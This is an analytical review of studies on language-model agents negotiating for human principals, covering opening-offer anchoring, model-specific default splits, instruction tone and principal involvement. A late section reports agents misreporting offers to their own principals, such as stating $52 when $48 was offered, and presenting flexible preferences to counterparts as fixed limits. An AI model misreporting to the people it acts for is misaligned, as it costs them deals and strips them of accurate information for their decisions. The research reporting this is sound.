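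The weight a principal puts on price could also affect the final price through the opening, if buyers who care more about price open lower. If the weight had a correlation of 0.6 with the opening price, and the opening price had a correlation of 0.9 with the final price, this route alone would produce a correlation of about 0.54 between the weight and the final price. If buyers opened some negotiations and sellers opened others, pooling them could hide some of this correlation, because an opening can reflect only the opener's weight. Still, the plots show only a weak link between the weight and the final price, which suggests that the openings contained little information about how much the principals cared about price.

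Something else must have made the openings differ. It may have been the rest of the package, since a buyer who wants a luxury interior may expect to pay more. The prompt also uses a truck at "around $35k" as its formatting example, and the instructions for the early turns repeat that figure, which is the middle of the overlap between the two sides' listed price ranges. The figure may well have pulled prices towards it, but it can't explain why a higher opening led to a higher final price, because every agent's prompt included it.

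An opening offer can predict a deal because it pulls the deal towards it or because it reflects what the principal needs. In the supply contracts that Liang and Xu studied, the first quantity proposed had a correlation of 0.91 with the final quantity when the buyer's copy opened, but only 0.16 when the seller's copy opened. If the pull were the only cause, it should have worked for both sides. The buyer's type varied in that study and the seller's production cost did not, so a buyer's opening could reflect how much that buyer needed, which probably explains part of the difference.

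### Buyers choose the car and sellers don't charge for it

The pattern is clearer in the other terms. When the two principals wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Since both sides' preferences were random, there was no reason for buyers to win so often unless sellers got something in return.

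Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior apparently weren't compensated with a higher price. The average price in those deals was less than $1,000 away from the average in deals where the buyer gave up theirs. That difference is tiny compared with the value of the terms in the experiment. Price accounts for 17% of the buyer's utility, and the five terms with options account for more than half, or over 10% each on average. Since the buyer's price range for a sedan is $25,000 wide, getting their way on one of these terms is worth very roughly $15,000 to a typical buyer.

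No real buyer would pay $15,000 for a colour, and this is a weakness of the experiment as well as of the models. A model that knows how dealerships work would let the customer choose the interior and charge a modest amount for it. The tiers don't show that this seller would value the interior at thousands of dollars. But the seller's instructions did list which options to push for and ruled out giving things away for free. The copies seem to have followed a default assumption that the customer chooses the car more than the seller's priorities.

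### Telling the agents what the other side wants

The four conditions differ in who receives a summary of the other principal's priorities. Cosentino and colleagues average the scores over agreed deals only. In the last two columns of the table, a failed negotiation counts as zero, the value of the walk-away point.

| Who is informed | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal | Buyer, with failures | Seller, with failures |
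|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.63 | 0.36 |

Informing both sides raised the buyer's score by about four standard errors. The seller's score fell by about one standard error, which could easily be chance. Informing only the seller seems to have helped the buyer and hurt the seller, much as the better-informed copies did worse in the grocery negotiations. But including failed negotiations eliminates the buyer's gain and increases the seller's loss. DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar pattern in agreed deals when only the seller was informed. The buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016.

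The agents' private reasoning did reflect the information. A language model read it and checked whether the priorities each agent attributed to the other side were among that side's true top five, in the right direction. Accuracy for informed buyers passed roughly 70% by the middle of the negotiation, but their prompt had given them the answers. Uninformed agents also did better than chance, which is stronger evidence that the model can infer priorities from a conversation.

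The agents didn't use their concessions to get something in return. When an agent moved its offer towards what it thought the other side wanted, it typically gained nothing on its own top priorities in the same turn, or lost a little. This measure would miss a gain that came two turns later, but the car prices suggest that sellers didn't get anything in return later either.

The layout of the prompts may have contributed. An informed agent saw the other side's priorities again at every turn, right before writing its message, while its own were in the system prompt at the start. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), which trains models to divide items, reports that models otherwise drift from their assigned values over long dialogues, so its prompts repeat those values at every turn. Repeating each agent's own priorities at every turn in the car sale would show whether informed sellers bargained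 poorly or had partly lost track of which side they represented.

Cosentino and colleagues tried a different remedy. Before every offer, both agents had to fill in a template with one term to concede, one to demand in return, and a package combining them. When both sides were informed, the buyer scored 0.725 without the template and 0.696 with it, while the seller scored 0.440 without it and 0.463 with it. The deals got no closer to the best available ones. Failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, but this may be noise, because the condition with no information and no template was run in both experiments and failed 13% of the time in one and 5% in the other.

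In one negotiation with the template, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in. The seller replied by offering accessories if the trade-in went back to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible trade, but the seller's ignored the buyer's. The template also added little, because the ordinary prompt already told agents to concede flexible terms to win critical ones. It didn't tell them how much of one term was worth how much of another, which they would need to know to judge a trade. DeepSeek-R1 got no clear benefit from the template either.

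### Other same-model negotiations

Models do better when they get exact values and fewer terms. In *The Price of Thought* (2025), Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues had copies of each model play Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players divide a few kinds of item, such as books and hats. Each player is told privately how many points each kind is worth to them. A split is optimal if neither player could score more without the other scoring less.

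In the English games where each copy tried to maximize its own score, Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning reached an optimal split 90% of the time and GPT-5 with reasoning 70%. *Game-theoretic LLM* (2024) reports a rate of 44% to 55% for people, depending on the game's difficulty, though they played different instances. The values differed in every game, so a habit such as halving everything would rarely have produced an optimal split. These results are therefore decent evidence that priorities can shape a deal between two copies. They don't show that both principals' priorities mattered equally, because giving one player every item can also be optimal.

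Without reasoning, GPT-5 reached an optimal split in only 17% of these games. The main problem was that in 12 of the 20 games, one of the copies submitted the wrong proposal after bargaining, often a different split from the one they had discussed, so they failed to complete a deal. An agent can therefore represent its principal's priorities in conversation but submit a proposal that doesn't reflect them.

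Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, ran a job negotiation over salary, bonus, start date, location and other terms. They measured how much of the largest possible joint gain each pair captured:

| Pair | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 with itself | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with itself | 95% |
| Business students | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with itself | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with itself | 75% |

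A scaffold that tracked the other side's likely preferences and planned each round raised Claude Opus 4.5's score to 90%, so extra structure can help even though the give-and-ask template didn't. But each side's priorities were the same in every run, so a model could score well by relying on what recruiters and candidates usually want and still fail a candidate who wants something unusual.

*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favourable result from negotiations over five issues between agents from two different model families. Both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue, yet 76.6% of deals missed it. Picking at random from the packages that both sides would accept would have done about as well. Two copies of one model could presumably overlook a shared interest in the same way.

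### What happens when only the priorities are reversed?

None of these studies reruns a negotiation with only one principal's priorities reversed. Li and colleagues ran a partly similar test. They showed a model the same finished transcript twice, changing only the model's own payoff sheet, and asked what one of the negotiators wanted most. The model was right 66.6% of the time when its own priorities matched that negotiator's and 51.6% when they were reversed. A model's priorities therefore affect how well it identifies a negotiator's, but this test can't show how they affect the deal, because the negotiation was already over.

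Hakimov and colleagues also used reversed preferences, in a game where two players in a sinking balloon must agree on which items to keep. In some games both players ranked the items the same way, and in others one ranking was the inverse of the other. With opposed rankings, the player who moved first scored higher in 12 of the 13 model settings with results. For GPT-5 with reasoning, the first player got 90% of the best score they could have had alone, and the second got 76%. The reported scores don't show whether inverting a ranking changed which items the players kept. Swapping the two players' rankings of the same items would show whether the choice of items depends on the principals' priorities or on the order of play.

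In the car sale, an experimenter could take a buyer for whom delivery is critical and price is flexible, swap the two labels, and rerun the negotiation with the same seller and opening price. If the buyer's priorities affect the deal, the price should be lower and the delivery date later.

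## Which defaults does a model bring, and does pairing it with itself strengthen them?

In the supply contracts that Liang and Xu studied, who gained from a deal depended heavily on which model the buyer and seller both used, not only on the principals' circumstances. Nine models each played both sides in the same 16 settings, which varied the buyer's demand, the two sides' patience and who made the first offer. Liang and Xu then repeated everything without messages, so the agents could only exchange numbers and accept or reject them. The table gives the buyer's average share of the surplus.

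| Model | Provider | With messages | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 37.9% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | OpenAI | 41.9% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 39.8% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 53.9% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 51.4% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 44.3% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 66.8% | 60.2% |
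| Qwen2.5-14B | Alibaba | 52.7% | 50.0% |

The seller made an average profit of $926 when both sides used GPT-5.2 and $131 when both used Qwen3-Max. The $131 is about $2 per unit, although production cost and resale price are $30 apart. A supplier whose Qwen3-Max agent negotiates with a copy of itself therefore gives nearly all of the gain to the buyer, and it may never notice because it still makes a small profit on every contract.

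Removing the messages barely changed the shares for the flagship models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max), so their defaults don't depend on persuasive language. The ranking of providers held only partly, although Liang and Xu conclude that it was preserved. Alibaba's models still gave buyers the most, but buyers' average share with OpenAI's models rose from 40% to 52%, overtaking Google's 46%, because OpenAI's two smaller models moved towards buyers. The provider is only a rough guide to a model's default, since Alibaba's three models are 39 points apart with messages, more than the 30 points between Alibaba's average and OpenAI's.

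### Is it a default share?

The flagship models' splits changed little when Liang and Xu removed any mention of patience from the prompts. With both sides equally patient, the buyer's share went from 39.3% to 38.7% for GPT-5.2, from 56.0% to 54.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 90.4% to 91.9% for Qwen3-Max. Making GPT-5.2 reason more or less before each move didn't change its split significantly either.

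In a more demanding test, Liang and Xu doubled the resale price from $60 to $120, which tripled the margin per unit. With two copies of GPT-5.2, the buyer's share rose only from 37.9% to 40.7%, though it would have reached nearly 80% if the price per unit had stayed the same. The copies raised the price enough to keep the split roughly constant, as they would if they defaulted to a particular share. By contrast, the share of GPT-4o-mini's buyers rose from 39.8% to 67.1%, most of the way to what an unchanged price would have given them. Liang and Xu ran this test only on OpenAI's models.

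The defaults may partly be reactions to the prompt, which mentioned a "private advantage" to the buyer's copy and an "information disadvantage" to the seller's copy. That wording could easily make a seller timid. But every model received the same wording, so the differences between models must come from the models. The defaults are also tendencies rather than fixed rules, since the split changed considerably with the two sides' patience when OpenAI's or Google's models negotiated with their own copies.

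### How opening habits can fix a price

A few simple habits could produce defaults like these. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, sellers opened at two to three times their limit, and buyers' agents answered with a first bid 34% to 40% below the asking price. That range is surprisingly narrow for five different models.

Suppose the bicycle seller's copy always opens at twice its limit, the buyer's copy always answers with a bid 35% lower, and the two then take turns moving halfway towards the other's last offer. If the seller's limit is $100, the ask is $200 and the first bid is $130. The seller comes down to $165, the buyer goes up to $147.50, the seller comes down to $156.25, and they end up at about $153, without the buyer's limit of $200 being used at any step.

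| Change | Ask | First bid | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $130 | $153 |
| Buyer's limit rises from $200 to $260 | $200 | $130 | $153 |
| Seller's limit rises from $100 to $110 | $220 | $143 | $169 |
| Seller's copy opens at 2.5 times its limit | $250 | $162.50 | $192 |

The price does not change with the buyer's limit (a response slope of zero) and changes too much with the seller's (a slope of about 1.5). If the model copy negotiating for the seller based its opening offer on the market price instead of the seller's limit, both slopes would be zero, as with a pure default price.

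The same habits produce a default share when the agents know the size of the surplus. If the buyer's copy always starts by claiming 85% of the surplus and the seller's copy by claiming 45%, which leaves the buyer 55%, meeting in the middle gives the buyer 70% of any surplus.

Real agents are less regular than this. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* describes a GPT-4o-mini buyer that offered $480, cut its offer to $475 and then $450, and later went back up to $480. But the paper's camera sales are also decent evidence that opening prices matter. Three older Gemini models acted as buyers, and in one version they made the first offer:

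| Buyer's model | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

If the buyer's first bid stayed the same and the two sides met in the middle, lowering the seller's opening price by $30 would cut the final price by $15. The first two models came close, with cuts of $12.50 and $14.80. For Gemini 1.5 Flash the cut was only $5.40, and it gained nothing by opening the talks itself. Differences of a few dollars could be noise.

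In the anchoring study by Takenami and colleagues, two copies of the same model negotiated over 161 items from Craigslist. In one condition, the seller's copy was told to start above its target price. In another, the buyer's copy was also warned that the seller would do this. The table shows where the average price fell between the buyer's target (0%) and the seller's target (100%).

| Model | No instruction | Seller opens high | Buyer warned |
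|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 | 69% | 97% | 83% |

All the models had the same items and targets, but their averages were up to 32 points apart without the instruction and at most 14 points apart with it. Much of the original difference may therefore have come from how high each model's sellers open by default. Warning the buyer's copy about the tactic undid between a sixth and a half of the increase, so knowing about it isn't enough to resist it fully.

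The effect may be smaller in newer models. When Takenami and colleagues tested o1 and QwQ, which reason at length, as buyers against a fixed seller, the high opening influenced them less. The buyer's copy also had no walk-away price at which to stop. An instruction to open high may make the seller's copy tougher for the rest of the talk, in which case the opening number explains only part of the effect.

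Making the first offer isn't an advantage in itself. In the supply contracts, buyers got 54.1% when they made the first offer and 52.8% when the seller did. What an agent asks for seems to matter more than going first.

### Do the copies adjust to a stronger position?

Opening habits would matter less if agents dropped them when their principal's position changed. Shah and colleagues tested this in their house sale by rewriting one side's circumstances and leaving the limits at $225,000 and $235,000. The strong seller has plenty of interest and no need to sell, while the weak one wants to get rid of the house in a recession. The strong buyer is an investor with other options. The weak buyer has small children, lives in an apartment and has no other house in view. These are the median prices when the agents also had details of the house and its neighbourhood:

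| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | $232,500 | $232,500 | $230,000 | $233,800 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $235,000 | $235,000 | $235,000 | $235,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $235,000 | $235,000 | $233,800 |

A stronger seller should get a higher price and a stronger buyer a lower one. With GPT-4.1-mini, the price fell when the buyer was stronger but didn't change with the seller's position. With o4-mini, both effects were reversed, and a seller desperate to leave the market got $8,700 more than one under no pressure. Including the runs without details of the house, 2 of the 16 comparisons moved in the right direction, 3 moved in the wrong direction and 11 showed no change.

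Some of this is excusable. Each side's circumstances were only in its own prompt, so a weak seller that didn't mention the recession needn't have lost anything by it. GPT-4.1-nano's copies were also already agreeing on the buyer's maximum price, so a stronger seller couldn't have got more, although a stronger buyer could have paid less and didn't.

The printed prompts give $225,000 as both the seller's minimum and the buyer's target, so the models did not come up with it on their own. This weakens Shah and colleagues' reading of it as a fixed point that the models favour. The models do differ in which end of the range they choose. Given the same prompts, copies of GPT-4.1-nano settled at the seller's best price and copies of GPT-4o-mini at the buyer's, and the principals' strength hardly mattered.

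### What changes when the other side uses a different model?

When one model negotiates for both sides, a habit that both agents share may go uncorrected. If the model treats a small markup over cost as a fair price, the seller's agent asks for little and the buyer's agent has no reason to offer more. A seller's agent built on another model might well hold out for a higher price.

Shared habits can also cancel out. An agent that opens aggressively and concedes slowly gets a larger share of the surplus whether it buys or sells, so two copies of it should end up near the middle. Liang and Xu make this argument about Gemini 3 Pro, which claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus in its first offers to other models. It did better than the other two flagship models as both buyer and seller, but the split was unremarkable when it negotiated with its own copy.

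Both arguments can be right about different habits. Hard bargaining favours whichever side the agent represents, so its effects cancel out when the same model represents both. But a model may also behave differently in each role. If it sells at a small markup but bargains hard as a buyer, it favours the buyer in both roles, so the effects add up when it negotiates with itself.

Liang and Xu had the three flagships negotiate with one another in both roles, in the same 16 settings. Combined with the same-model results, this gives the buyer's average share for every possible pairing:

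| Seller's model | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

If a model's effects as buyer and as seller add up, the six mixed pairings can predict the three same-model ones. For example, replacing a Gemini buyer with a GPT-5.2 buyer lowers the buyer's share by 12.6 points against a Qwen3-Max seller. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, the same replacement should lower it from 54.3% to 41.7%. The same calculation with the other mixed pairings gives 40.9%, so the predicted buyer's share when GPT-5.2 plays both sides is about 41%.

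The buyer's predicted share when a model negotiates with itself is 41% for GPT-5.2 (actual 38%), 56% for Gemini 3 Pro (actual 54%) and 84% for Qwen3-Max (actual 91%). Most of each model's default with its own copy therefore also appears when it negotiates with other models. Compared with the average of the three models in the same role, Qwen3-Max raises the buyer's share by about 8 points when it buys and 16 when it sells, while GPT-5.2 lowers it by 10 and 9. For both models, the two effects add up when the model plays both sides. Gemini 3 Pro raises the buyer's share by 3 points when it buys and lowers it by 7 when it sells, so its effects largely cancel.

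Each gap between prediction and result has a standard error of very roughly two points. The gaps for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could easily be chance, but Qwen3-Max's extra 7 points probably aren't, especially since a share can't go above 100%, which should have held the actual figure down. So pairing Qwen3-Max with itself seems to strengthen its default a little more than adding up its habits would predict. Either way, a Qwen3-Max seller earned far less against its own copy ($131) than against Gemini 3 Pro ($315) or GPT-5.2 ($467).

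Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, show a weaker hint of the same pattern. Buyers got an average of 40% when each model faced its own copy and 44% when the two models faced each other.

The tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues suggests the opposite. As a seller, o3 took 88.4% of the surplus against Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 67.7% against a copy of itself, because o3 is also a stubborn buyer. Under the same assumption that the two effects add up, the buyer's share predicted from the other 24 pairings is 33.5% when o3 plays itself and 48.3% when DeepSeek-V3 does. The actual shares were 32.3% and 48.5%, so pairing either model with itself had little or no extra effect.

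Putting another model on one side can also replace one default with another. If one model tends towards $150 for the bicycle, another tends towards $170 and they meet halfway, the price will be near $160 whatever the limits are. The flagships' averages look a bit like this, with buyers getting 61.1% in same-model pairs and 60.5% in mixed ones. The mixed pairs covered a narrower range, 43% to 79% instead of 38% to 91%, but a less extreme split isn't necessarily more responsive to the principals.

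### Do same-model pairs respond less to patience?

Patience is a better test of that, because Liang and Xu varied it in both kinds of pairing. They compared an impatient buyer facing a patient seller with a patient buyer facing an impatient seller. The buyer's share rose from 46.1% to 80.6% (about 35 points) in mixed flagship pairs and from 40.2% to 70.9% (about 31 points) in same-model pairs.

The second figure pools all nine models, six of which are weaker than the flagships, and Liang and Xu don't report same-model flagships separately for each patience setting. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that facing a copy makes agents slightly less responsive. OpenAI's three models, each paired with itself, moved by 39.5 points, more than the mixed flagships, so the models from Google and Alibaba must have averaged only about 26.

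Alibaba's models are probably the main reason. When the buyer became impatient and the seller stayed patient, the buyer's share fell from 51.0% to 28.5% in Google's same-model pairs, but only from 70.2% to 68.3% in Alibaba's. Liang and Xu report in their appendix that, among same-model pairs, flagship buyers exploited an impatient seller more than baseline buyers did, while the tiers differed little in the other patience settings. The swing for flagships is therefore probably larger than 31 points, and the apparent difference from mixed pairs could disappear or reverse.

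Qwen3-Max is an exception. Against their own copy, its buyers averaged 91.4% of the surplus over the four combinations of buyer's and seller's patience that Liang and Xu tested, and 90.4% in the one where both sides were equally patient. Since no share exceeded 100%, these averages imply that swapping which side was more patient moved the split by at most 25 points, and that an impatient Qwen3-Max buyer still took at least 75% of the surplus against a patient copy of itself. Against patient sellers using GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro, an impatient Qwen3-Max buyer took 53%.

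## Do instructions written by real people change the outcome?

Researchers wrote every prompt for the supply contracts and described each principal almost entirely with numbers. Real people also tell an agent how to behave, for instance to be friendly or to start with a low bid. If these instructions change the deal, a model's default share may matter less in practice than it does in experiments. But two people in the same position could then get different prices just because they worded their instructions differently.

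### Asking prices and tone in Project Deal

Anthropic collected instructions from 69 of its employees for Project Deal, a December 2025 experiment. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic turned each person's answers into a system prompt for their agent.

The agents then traded in four parallel markets with no further human input. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, so every deal there was a same-model negotiation. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees exchanged goods from only one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

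One participant didn't want colleagues to think of him as a haggler, while another told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying. Anthropic used Claude to identify from the interviews which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining. Aggressive sellers' items went for about $6 more, but these sellers had also stated asking prices about $26 higher on average, which explained almost all of the difference. Once Anthropic accounted for asking prices, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on sellers' prices. They also had no significant effect on the chance of selling, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

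It makes sense that a number would matter more than tone, because an asking price gives the agent a figure to post and defend. An instruction to be tough leaves the model to decide how much to ask for and how fast to concede, so the agent can sound tough and still bargain as it usually does. The buyer of the folding bicycle had asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent did so throughout. But its first post announced that it had up to $100 to spend, and it told the seller that $75 was fair for a bike in good shape.

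However, nobody assigned the asking prices or the tone at random. Someone selling a snowboard will ask for more than someone selling ping-pong balls, and will get more, even if the agent ignores the asking price. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a seller would gain by asking more for the same item. Even if the higher asking prices caused the whole $6, each extra dollar asked would have added only about 23 cents to the price. Anthropic could easily have added a randomised test, since the same people and items appeared in all four markets. It could have raised the asking price or toughened the tone for a random half of the participants in one market and for the other half in another.

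The results for tone are also imprecise. The estimates and p-values that Anthropic reports imply roughly these 95% intervals:

| Comparison | Effect on price | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive seller, asking price accounted for | +$0.95 | −$0.80 to +$2.70 |
| Aggressive buyer | +$0.56 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |
| Opus sells instead of Haiku | +$2.68 | +$0.30 to +$5.10 |
| Opus buys instead of Haiku | −$2.45 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |

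Aggressive buyers could have saved $3 per item without the test detecting it, which is more than the estimated saving from having Opus instead of Haiku as the buyer's agent. So the data don't firmly support Anthropic's conclusion that the model mattered much more than the prompt. The estimate in the first row needs extra caution because Anthropic gives it in dollars but describes a regression on the fraction of the gap between asking and minimum price that the agent captured.

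### How much did the same item's price vary by chance?

The two all-Opus markets would offer the best comparison, because everyone had the same model and the same instructions in both. Anthropic doesn't report how far apart an item's two prices were there, but its results from the mixed markets allow a rough estimate. In those, 44 items sold twice, once through an Opus agent and once through a Haiku agent. Opus agents got $3.64 more on average, with a p-value of 0.011, which implies that the price difference had a standard deviation of about $9. If the two prices varied independently, each had a standard deviation of about $6.

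That is large compared with the median sale price of $12. A few expensive items probably account for much of it, such as a lab-grown ruby that sold for $65 through Opus and $35 through Haiku. The estimate also includes differences between the buyers and between the buyers' models, so prices in the two all-Opus markets were probably closer together. Still, a seller who got $6 more than expected for one item couldn't reasonably attribute the difference to the instructions.

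### One car, one pair of limits, hundreds of authors

Imas, Lee and Misra reported in *Agentic Interactions* (December 2025) that who writes an agent's instructions has a large effect on the outcome. Each participant wrote two sets of instructions, one for an agent buying a used Toyota Camry and one for an agent selling it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents had a surplus of $4,000 to divide. Participants could simulate negotiations and revise their instructions as often as they liked. They earned a bonus of $1 for every $1,000 of surplus their agents won, averaged over the two roles.

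The researchers then paired each agent with many counterparts, which separates the effect of the person who wrote its instructions from the effect of the counterparts it happened to face. eLLMo, a company that sells simulated buyers and so has an interest in the result, summarizes the study in *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*. According to that summary, 299 people wrote instructions, 304 negotiated the same sale directly with each other, and all the agents ran on one model.

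According to Bronevetsky's notes on Imas's talk *Agentic Interactions* (2026), about 73% of the variation in outcomes depended on who wrote the instructions. The text of the instructions, converted into numbers that capture its meaning, explained 63%, and the writers' measured traits explained 17%. These percentages overlap because the agents knew nothing about the writers, so a trait could affect the deal only through what the person wrote.

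eLLMo reports that the agents' outcomes had 16.5% more variance than those of the human pairs, which makes the standard deviation only about 8% larger. About 35% of deals between people were even splits, compared with 14% between agents, and some agents left the seller with almost none of the surplus. A model that always pulled strongly towards an even split would not produce these results. The even splits that did occur are hard to interpret, because $20,000 was both the equal-split price and the middle of the car's stated market range.

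Every seller had the same $18,000 alternative, every buyer had the same $22,000 alternative, and everyone had the same goal, so differences in the principals' circumstances can't explain the wide spread of prices. If one seller's agent got $18,500 and another's got $21,000, the $2,500 gap would come from how the sellers and their counterparts wrote their instructions, and from chance. If the agents had responded only to their principals' limits and goals, the price would have been about the same every time.

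The experiment also discouraged people from relying on fixed limits. Participants had to write a strategy that would work for different values of the car and the alternatives, and Bronevetsky reports that the experiment used strict minimum and maximum prices as examples of bad instructions. This advice was sensible for the task, but it means the results can't show what happens when a seller raises a minimum from $18,000 to $19,000.

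Imas and colleagues call the ability to write instructions that serve one's goal "machine fluency". Bronevetsky's notes list demographics, behaviour in economic games and negotiation experience as the best predictors of outcomes. Women did worse than men when they sold the car themselves, but eLLMo reports that women's selling agents did better than men's. All the measured traits together explained only 17% of the variation, however, so they are a poor guide to whether a particular person will write good instructions.

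### Do the two experiments conflict?

Anthropic describes its result for tone as somewhat in tension with the Camry study, but both results could easily be right. Imas and colleagues measured the combined effect of everything in a person's instructions, including opening offers, concessions and arguments. Anthropic tested a single yes-or-no label, which grouped people who had asked for a specific tactic, such as a low first bid, with people who may just have wanted an assertive manner. That label could explain very little of the outcome even if the full instructions had a large effect.

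Participants also had more control in the Camry study than in Project Deal. Those in the Camry study wrote a whole strategy, watched it play out and revised it. Project Deal's participants answered questions for a few minutes and never saw their agent negotiate before the markets opened. Turning their interviews into prompts may have removed some of what made their instructions distinctive.

There was also much less money to bargain over in Project Deal. A strategy that wins an extra 10% of the surplus gains $400 on the Camry, but only 80 cents on a $12 item with perhaps $8 between the two sides' limits. A gain that small would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between markets.

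The two studies also seem to disagree about whether better models matter. Imas and colleagues found that they made little difference, while in Project Deal having Opus was an advantage, most clearly when the other side had Haiku. Opus sellers averaged $24.18 against Haiku buyers and $18.63 against Opus buyers, though these averages cover different items. Both findings could hold if Imas and colleagues upgraded the buyer's and seller's agents together, since neither side would then have gained an advantage over the other.

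### Friendly agents close more deals on worse terms

A much larger experiment did find effects of tone. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, a rental agreement and a job offer. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the same model again negotiated for both sides. GPT-4.5 scored how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth.

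Warm agents reached agreement more often than colder agents in both the price negotiation and the negotiations with several terms. When they reached agreement, they claimed less value than colder agents, while dominant agents claimed more. In the negotiations with several terms, warm agents still earned more points overall because more of their negotiations ended in a deal. Measuring only the prices of completed deals would therefore understate how well warm agents do.

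The lower value per deal may be partly because warm agents accept deals with small gains that tougher agents would refuse. The participants also chose their own wording, so warm instructions may have differed from cold ones in other ways, such as how carefully they explained the task. Neither the competition nor Project Deal assigned tone at random.

Following an instruction about tone can also work against the person who gave it. According to MIT Sloan, many participants expected a ruthless agent to do best, but cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse. If someone asks for ruthlessness because they want a good deal, an agent that obeys may lose a deal they would have been happy with.

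The competition shows that the tone of an instruction can affect whether the two sides reach a deal, even when their limits stay the same. It didn't measure how far a deal moves when a principal's limit changes, because everyone negotiated the same exercises with the same standard facts.

### What happens when the principal stays involved?

In all of these experiments, people gave their instructions in advance and then left the agent alone. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested what changes when one principal remains available. GPT-5.6 Terra played the principals, so the study doesn't examine how real people instruct their agents. It covered seven negotiation games and eight models, with the same model acting as both agents in every game.

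In the basic version, each agent read its principal's preferences in its prompt. In the other version, one agent had to ask its principal about those preferences before the talks, could ask again later, and needed the principal's consent to close a deal. That agent earned 13.7% more on average. When the principal took part only in the first conversation, the closest match to Project Deal's interviews, the gain was 7.0%. When the principal answered every question with "I'll leave it to you", there was no gain.

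The principals probably helped mainly by pushing their agents to hold out for more. With a principal present, agents made 5.0 offers on average instead of 2.9 and usually conceded less each time. The gain doesn't seem to come from agents understanding their principals' circumstances better. It was about 26% in a game where two players divide $100, and a principal there has little to explain beyond wanting more money. In the two games where each player privately values several kinds of item, a principal has the most useful information to pass on, yet the gain was close to zero.

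Agents also misstated their principals' limits more often when a principal was present. They presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.35% of runs with a principal and 2.92% without one. In one case, the principal called a figure a strong target, not a minimum, and asked the agent not to invent a stricter limit. The agent then told the other side the figure was non-negotiable. A false minimum can win a concession or prevent a worthwhile deal, and on average this tactic had almost no relationship with what the agent earned.

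Pan and colleagues also found that agents misreported the negotiation to their own principals, or left out an important alternative, in 13% of runs. The rate ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In one example, the agent reported an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48. A seller with a minimum of $50 would want to accept the first and reject the second, so stating a limit clearly is not enough if the agent misreports the offer.

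## Can prompting or training make deals follow the principals more closely?

An agent can earn more for its principal without responding any more to the principal's circumstances. Suppose two copies of a model always agree on $150 for the bicycle, and the seller then tells its agent to open $50 higher. If the copies still settle halfway between their opening offers, the price rises to $175, whether the seller's limit is $100 or $140. A remedy should be judged by whether the deal changes when the principal's position changes, but most studies of remedies report only profits and deal rates.

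### What better instructions can do

Repeatedly telling agents that a limit is absolute mainly prevents deals beyond it. Bergemann and colleagues' strict prompt also gave agents expert advice on opening offers and concessions. Buyers' average shares still ranged from 11.6% to 61.8% across pairings with the same items and limits, so even this detailed prompt didn't override the models' own tendencies.

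A numerical target gives the agent a figure to defend, but the price will follow the principal's limit only if the target depends on that limit. The instruction "open $80 above the minimum" ties the opening offer to the seller's limit, but "open at $180" leaves it as unrelated to that limit as a habit of the model's would. A fixed target could even become a default price, as the buyer's $225,000 target may have for GPT-4o-mini in the house sale that Shah and colleagues studied.

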